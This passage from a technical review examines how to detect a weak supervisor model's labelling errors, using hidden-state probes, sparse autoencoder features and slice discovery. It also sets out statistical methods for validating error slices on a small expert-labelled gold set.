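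The same control would be useful for weak labels. If a classifier that uses only the words of a question predicts the supervisor's errors as well as a probe on the supervisor's hidden states, those states add nothing to the prediction, and an independent encoder may work equally well.

### Wrong answers that a model endorses

Even a successful probe on the supervisor's own states may miss the most harmful errors. When asked to check its answers, a language model usually accepts the right ones and rejects some of the wrong ones, so a probe could learn to detect whether the model accepts an answer instead of whether the answer is correct.

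Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors several times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, asked the model whether each of the two was correct, and discarded cases in which it was unsure. This produced four groups of answers, with average hidden states as follows:

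- A: right answers that the model endorsed
- B: right answers that it rejected
- C: wrong answers that it endorsed
- D: wrong answers that it rejected

The difference A − D, which separates the two groups where truth and endorsement agree, is the sum of two directions:

endorsement direction = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness direction = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to check it. Lu estimated each direction from one subject and used it to rank answers in the other, looking only at cases where truth and endorsement conflicted. The endorsement direction identified endorsed answers with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction identified right answers with AUCs from 0.17 to 0.44, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Even a direction based only on correctness labels ranked endorsed wrong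 answers above rejected right ones in all eight comparisons.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. When asked to check its labels, it rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. A probe that detects whether the supervisor endorses a label lets us discard those 90, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.4%. But the supervisor endorses the other 40 wrong labels, so the probe gives no reason to doubt them.

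Lu selected strong conflicts, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary data. Lu also used simple directions between averages, and a more flexible probe, or one trained on the specific task, might do better.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers one explanation for the difficulty. It distinguishes wrong answers with no basis in what the model has learned from wrong answers that follow a misleading association. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two often appear together. Hidden states for this second kind of error largely overlap with those for correct answers, since the model is recalling something it learned in both cases. Clustering the supervisor's own hidden states could therefore reveal questions on which it has learned nothing relevant, but leave errors caused by misleading associations mixed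 in with correct answers. A different model would help with those errors only if it hadn't learned the same associations.

### What hidden states add to a model's outputs

A supervisor's hidden states aren't always available, so it matters how much worse error detection gets without them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this for two small models answering cybersecurity questions. Their baseline used the text of the question and answer, the probabilities of the words the model chose, and the model's consistency over repeated attempts. They then added a probe on the model's hidden states.

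In one task, the models had to recall the official identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | AUC from outputs | AUC from hidden states | AUC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
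| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

A hidden-state probe reached an AUC of 0.94, but adding it to the outputs raised the AUC by less than 0.002. Invented identifiers are easy to detect from the identifier alone, which gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen. Hidden states added more on multiple choice, partly because the baseline for Llama used only the option it had chosen. When Li, Ma and Wang added Llama's written explanation to that baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

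The probes used only the answering model's own hidden states, so the study doesn't show whether a student's states would add more. It suggests testing any embedding space against the supervisor's outputs before concluding that the space reveals something new.

### Raw embeddings and sparse features

Hidden states may be easier to use after processing by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often describe a single feature in words, so when several errors share a feature, its description might also describe the errors.

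*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) used such features to compare predictions by whether they were correct and whether the model was confident. Some features were associated only with uncertainty, some only with incorrectness, and some with both. This is more encouraging than Lu's result, because features tied only to incorrectness might help detect confident mistakes.

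*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared raw and sparse representations for recognizing groups of online comments. The raw embeddings came from the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the sparse features came from its final layer. An algorithm repeatedly chose a comment, obtained a label for whether it belonged to the group, and retrained a classifier. Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about worked better than choosing at random. The table gives the best results for comments tagged "disagree".

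| Representation | Classifier | Best accuracy | Comments labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw embeddings | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

Neither representation was clearly better. Raw embeddings gave the highest accuracy, but the neural network needed careful tuning. Sparse features helped the support vector machine, a simpler classifier, reach higher accuracy with fewer labels. The representations came from different layers, which could explain some of the difference. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how many comments belonged to the group.

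The number of labels needed also depended on the kind of group. A few hundred were enough to recognize comments tagged "female" or "christian", which tend to share particular words, but for "disagree" and "sad", accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. A supervisor's errors on a topic may likewise be much easier to collect than its errors on a tone such as sarcasm.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues defined the groups from existing tags and reported no error rates for them, so the groups may not be true error slices. The method also starts with examples of the group it looks for. It could help someone find more members of a slice they already suspect, but the experiment doesn't show that sparse features would reveal an unknown one.

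### Why a successful probe may not produce clusters

None of these probing experiments tested whether wrong answers form groups. A probe can succeed where clustering fails, especially when the embeddings have many coordinates (see the first section).

Suppose hidden states vary independently along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Wrong labels are, on average, 2 units further along one direction than right labels and no different along the other 99. A probe that finds this direction has an AUC of 0.92. But the average squared distance is 200 between two right labels and 204 between a right label and a wrong one. Individual squared distances typically vary by about 28, so a clustering algorithm can barely detect the extra 4.

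Ashuach and colleagues' probes and Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned models could therefore succeed in a space where slice discovery finds nothing. They also had far more labelled examples than a typical gold set provides. On the larger datasets, Ashuach and colleagues trained each probe on about 9,000 questions. With only 300 gold labels, many directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional hidden states would separate right from wrong by chance.

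## How can a small gold set show which space to use?

To avoid choosing an embedding space because of a chance pattern, we have to look for patterns in one part of the gold set and test them on another. No published study seems to have done this for a weak supervisor, so we infer the procedure below from work on slice discovery, language-model evaluation and medical statistics.

1. Divide the gold set at random into a discovery half and a checking half. If several inputs share a source, such as questions about the same document, keep them in the same half.
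2. Run the same slicing algorithm on the discovery half in each embedding space, trying the same number of settings in each.
3. Fix the resulting slices. Assign each checking input to a slice using only its embedding and its weak label, since unchecked inputs have nothing else.
4. Calculate the error rate of each slice in the checking half.
5. Train a probe in each space on the discovery half, and compare the probes' AUCs on the checking half.
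6. Put the supervisor's confidence through the same tests, as a baseline.

Each embedding space has to be tried with the same number of settings because slice discovery is sensitive to its settings, as SpotCheck showed. Trying ten settings with CLIP and one with the student would favour CLIP even if the two spaces were equally good.

The checking half is necessary because slice discovery can pick the failures out of a group that the model mostly handles well. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a classifier gets 90% of zebra photographs right, but a method that returns only the other 10% makes the classifier's accuracy on zebras look like zero. Using true labels to assign the checking inputs to slices would cause the same problem, because the algorithm would sort the mistakes into the suspicious slices.

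Unlike a single split of the gold set, cross-validation uses every input for both training and testing. But the training sets overlap, so the results from different folds aren't independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated comparisons between equally good models. A paired t-test across ten folds found a difference about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and 77% of the time when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. *Masked by Consensus* used paired t-tests across folds, so the small advantages it reports as significant are less certain than they look, although they were consistent across models and factual datasets.

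### Which slices stand out?

Suppose the gold set has 400 inputs and the supervisor mislabels 20% of them. The checking half then has 200 inputs and about 40 wrong labels. Three of the proposed slices might give these results:

| Slice | Wrong labels | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval | Chance of at least as many in a random group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 38 | 50% | 35% to 65% | 0.000003 |
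| B | 10 of 25 | 40% | 23% to 59% | 0.011 |
| C | 3 of 8 | 38% | 14% to 69% | 0.20 |

Slice A stands out, because its whole interval is well above 20%. Slice C could easily have an ordinary error rate. If p is the observed error rate, n is the number of checking inputs in the slice and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For slice A, this is (0.551 ± 0.167) ÷ 1.101.

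The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small slices. For a slice with no wrong labels out of eight, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 32%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both formulas on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. The familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly for small samples, but Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method did well.

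The last column of the table uses the test from *FreaAI* (2021), a method for finding weak slices in tables of data. It gives the probability that a random group of n checking inputs would contain at least k of the 40 wrong labels:

Σ<sub>x≥k</sub> C(40, x) C(160, n − x) ÷ C(200, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A low probability doesn't make a slice worth acting on, because with a very large gold set, a slice with an error rate of 22% could pass the test. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) therefore also requires a minimum effect size. The effect size is √2 times the difference in average loss between the slice and the remaining data, divided by the square root of the sum of the variances of their losses. If we count each wrong label as a loss of 1, slice A has an average loss of 0.50 and the remaining inputs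 0.13 (21 wrong labels among 162). The effect size is 0.87, which is large by the usual rule of thumb.

### Allowing for the number of attempts

Slice B would be fairly convincing if it were the only slice tested, since its interval excludes 20%. But if we test five slices in each of three spaces, some may look bad by chance. For m independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false find is

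1 − 0.95<sup>m</sup>

Chung and colleagues give the example of eight independent tests at the 5% level, where the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. With 15 tests it is 54%. If someone tries 5, 10 and 20 clusters in all three spaces and tests every cluster, that makes 105 tests, and the chance is above 99%. Slices from different spaces often share inputs, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

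The simplest way to limit the problem is to choose the number of clusters and other settings on the discovery half, so that only the final slices need testing. The Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, the threshold is 0.0033, so slice A passes and slice B fails.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of finds that are false. It ranks the probabilities from lowest to highest and compares the one at rank r with r × 0.05/15. If slice B ranks second, its threshold is 0.0067 and it still fails. If two more slices had lower probabilities than B, B would rank fourth, and it would pass with a threshold of 0.0133.

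Both corrections require knowing the number of tests in advance. Chung and colleagues use alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance of false-positive risk, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each significant result. It would suit someone who tries one encoder after another without first deciding when to stop.

Another option, which accounts for overlap between slices, is to keep the slices fixed, randomly reassign the 40 wrong labels among the 200 checking inputs, and record the lowest probability that any slice gets. After a thousand repetitions, a slice counts as a find only if its original probability is lower than the recorded value in at least 95% of them.

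If a slice looks promising but uncertain, collecting more expert labels may help more than further statistical analysis. Suppose an expert checks 40 new inputs from slice C and finds that 16 have wrong labels. Based on these new inputs alone, the interval for the slice's error rate is 26% to 55%, which is strong evidence that errors are concentrated there.

### Comparing probes with each other and with confidence

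The probes' AUCs need a paired comparison, because each probe scores the same checking inputs and a difficult input can lower both scores. The software package *pROC* does this with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample from the checking inputs, with replacement, keeping the original numbers of right and wrong labels.
2. Calculate both AUCs on that sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat 2,000 times and calculate the standard deviation of the differences.
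4. Divide the observed difference by that standard deviation.

Suppose the student's probe has an AUC of 0.80 and CLIP's has 0.74. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.04, the probes are only 1.5 standard deviations apart. Two equally good probes would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time.

Probe training must finish before the comparison starts. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* makes this point about DeLong's test, a common alternative to the bootstrap. The test assumes that the models are fixed and that the test data are independent of the data used to train them. Neither method measures how much the probes would change if they were trained on a different discovery half, and with 200 training inputs they could change a lot.

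The bootstrap should also keep related inputs together. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* compared image encoders on photographs of eyes, and resampled patients instead of photographs because most patients contributed two. If several questions were about the same document, one would resample documents instead of questions.

A small gold set can detect only large differences between probes. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from an AUC of 0.80. A difference of 0.10 requires 36 to 142 cases in each group (here, wrong labels and right labels), and a difference of 0.02 requires 909 to 3,709. The checking half in the example has 40 wrong labels, so it might detect a difference of 0.10, but detecting one of 0.02 would take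 thousands of checking inputs. Most of the differences in *Masked by Consensus* were that small.

The supervisor's confidence is an important baseline because it needs no embeddings. If 19 of the 38 checking inputs with the lowest confidence are also mislabeled, slice A is no better than confidence for filtering. It may still be useful if its members share a describable property. A probe trained on both confidence and embeddings is also worth comparing with confidence alone.

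### Scaling, dimensions and layers

Embeddings from different models have different numbers of dimensions, which can affect the comparison. In Domino, for example, the same γ gives the labels less influence in a space with more dimensions. A reasonable approach is to rescale the dimensions to equal variance, as *Masked by Consensus* did for its probes, and then reduce every space to the same number of dimensions. No study seems to have tested whether this makes comparisons between spaces fairer.

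Some evidence favours reducing the embeddings with methods that preserve neighbourhoods, such as t-SNE, over PCA. When Plumb and colleagues ran PlaneSpot on COCO photographs, the discovery rate was 0.48 with two dimensions from scvis or t-SNE and 0.33 with two from PCA. Yu and colleagues similarly saw clearer clusters in t-SNE and UMAP maps of celebrity portraits than in PCA maps. Standard t-SNE can't place new inputs in an existing map, so one would have to run it on both halves of the gold set and the unchecked data together. This doesn't bias the test, because the reduction uses no true labels.

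The number of clusters has a large effect, and Konforti and colleagues note that people often choose it by rules of thumb. For the methods they compared with CB-SLICE, they chose between 2 and 20 slices using the silhouette score, which is high when inputs are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest. Plumb and colleagues used a criterion that balances fit against the number of clusters. Both approaches work without knowing the true slices, but the resulting clusters may not isolate errors.

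A small gold set further limits the number of clusters. With five equal clusters, each has 40 of the 200 checking inputs and passes the threshold for 15 tests if at least 15 of their labels (38%) are wrong. With 25 clusters, each has only eight checking inputs, and at least six of their labels (75%) must be wrong. Larger clusters are therefore easier to confirm, but they may combine a small error slice with many correctly labelled inputs.

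Plain k-means may also be too simple. In Konforti and colleagues' experiments, its precision-at-10 was between 0.05 and 0.21, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. They think one reason is that k-means ignores the errors when it forms clusters.

Each layer of a model is another space to test. *Masked by Consensus* probed every fifth layer and the last, which came to six or seven layers per model. Doing the same for both supervisor and student would add at least a dozen spaces. It is safer to use the discovery half to choose one layer from each model. For the supervisor, later layers are a sensible first choice on factual questions, as the previous section explained. No one seems to have compared layers by the error slices they reveal.

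### Joining spaces or combining their slices

Two spaces may reveal different errors. One way to use both is to concatenate each input's two embeddings. The squared distance between two inputs is then the sum of their squared distances in the two spaces. If squared distances average 1 in CLIP's space and 200 in the student's, the student's space will determine almost every cluster. Dividing each embedding by the square root of its space's average squared distance before concatenating gives the two spaces equal influence.

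There seems to be no published test of joined spaces for slice discovery, and evidence from other tasks shows modest gains. In *Compressed Concatenation of Small Embedding Models* (2025), two joined text encoders averaged 0.518 on six retrieval benchmarks, compared with 0.507 and 0.494 for the encoders separately. Compressing the joined embedding to a third of its width reduced the score to 0.509. *Multiple Word Embeddings for Increased Diversity of Representation* (2020) warns that joining two arbitrary embeddings may not help, and recommends choosing ones that represent words differently.

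*The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) has the closest experiment to detecting wrong labels. It used learned embeddings and hand-designed features to predict whether software patches were correct. Combining the predictions of separate classifiers gave an AUC of 0.822, an improvement of 2 to 5 percentage points over either set of features. Joining the features before classification identified some patches that neither set could identify alone. But trained classifiers like these can learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates, which a clustering algorithm can't easily do. If only one space separates the errors from the correct labels, adding the other before clustering may hide them.

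The alternative is to run slice discovery in each space and keep every slice that passes the corrected test. This also allows slices to overlap. Chung and colleagues note that a decision tree divides the data into separate groups, so it can find at most one of two overlapping slices, and ordinary clusters have the same limit. Searching two spaces could find questions about dates in the first and questions with double negations in the second, even if some questions belong to both slices.

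An error that appears in more than one slice should count only once. If a CLIP slice contains 19 wrong labels, a student slice contains 16, and 12 are in both, the two slices together contain 23 of the 40. Combining slices is probably the better first choice, because each slice still comes from one space and you can test it separately on the gold set.

### If no space shows concentrated errors

Even if no slice passes, a probe may predict which labels are wrong better than confidence does. If so, we can use the probe to filter out those labels.

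If the probes also fail, the gold set may be too small. Suppose a slice covers 5% of the data and half its labels are wrong. About 10 of the 200 checking inputs would fall in the slice, and at least seven of them would need wrong labels for it to pass the threshold for 15 tests. Even if we used the discovery half to find exactly the right slice, the slice would pass only about 17% of the time. With a gold set four times as large, it would pass about 92% of the time.

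If no space reveals an error slice, we can plant one to test whether the procedure is sensitive enough. For example, we could mark half the labels on questions about dates as wrong in both halves of the gold set, then rerun the procedure. If no space reveals the planted slice either, the first result is only weak evidence that there are no real slices of that size.

If the gold set is large enough, the main remaining explanations are that the errors are scattered at random or that every space lacks the feature they share. The embeddings alone can't show which is true, so an expert could read the mislabelled inputs in the discovery half and look for a common property, such as sarcasm. They could then tag sarcastic inputs in the checking half, without seeing which labels are wrong, and test that group as one more slice. If that slice passes, the next step is to find an encoder that represents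 sarcasm.

If the expert finds nothing either, the errors are more likely to be random. Experiments by Burns and colleagues suggested that random errors may harm the student less than errors with a pattern.
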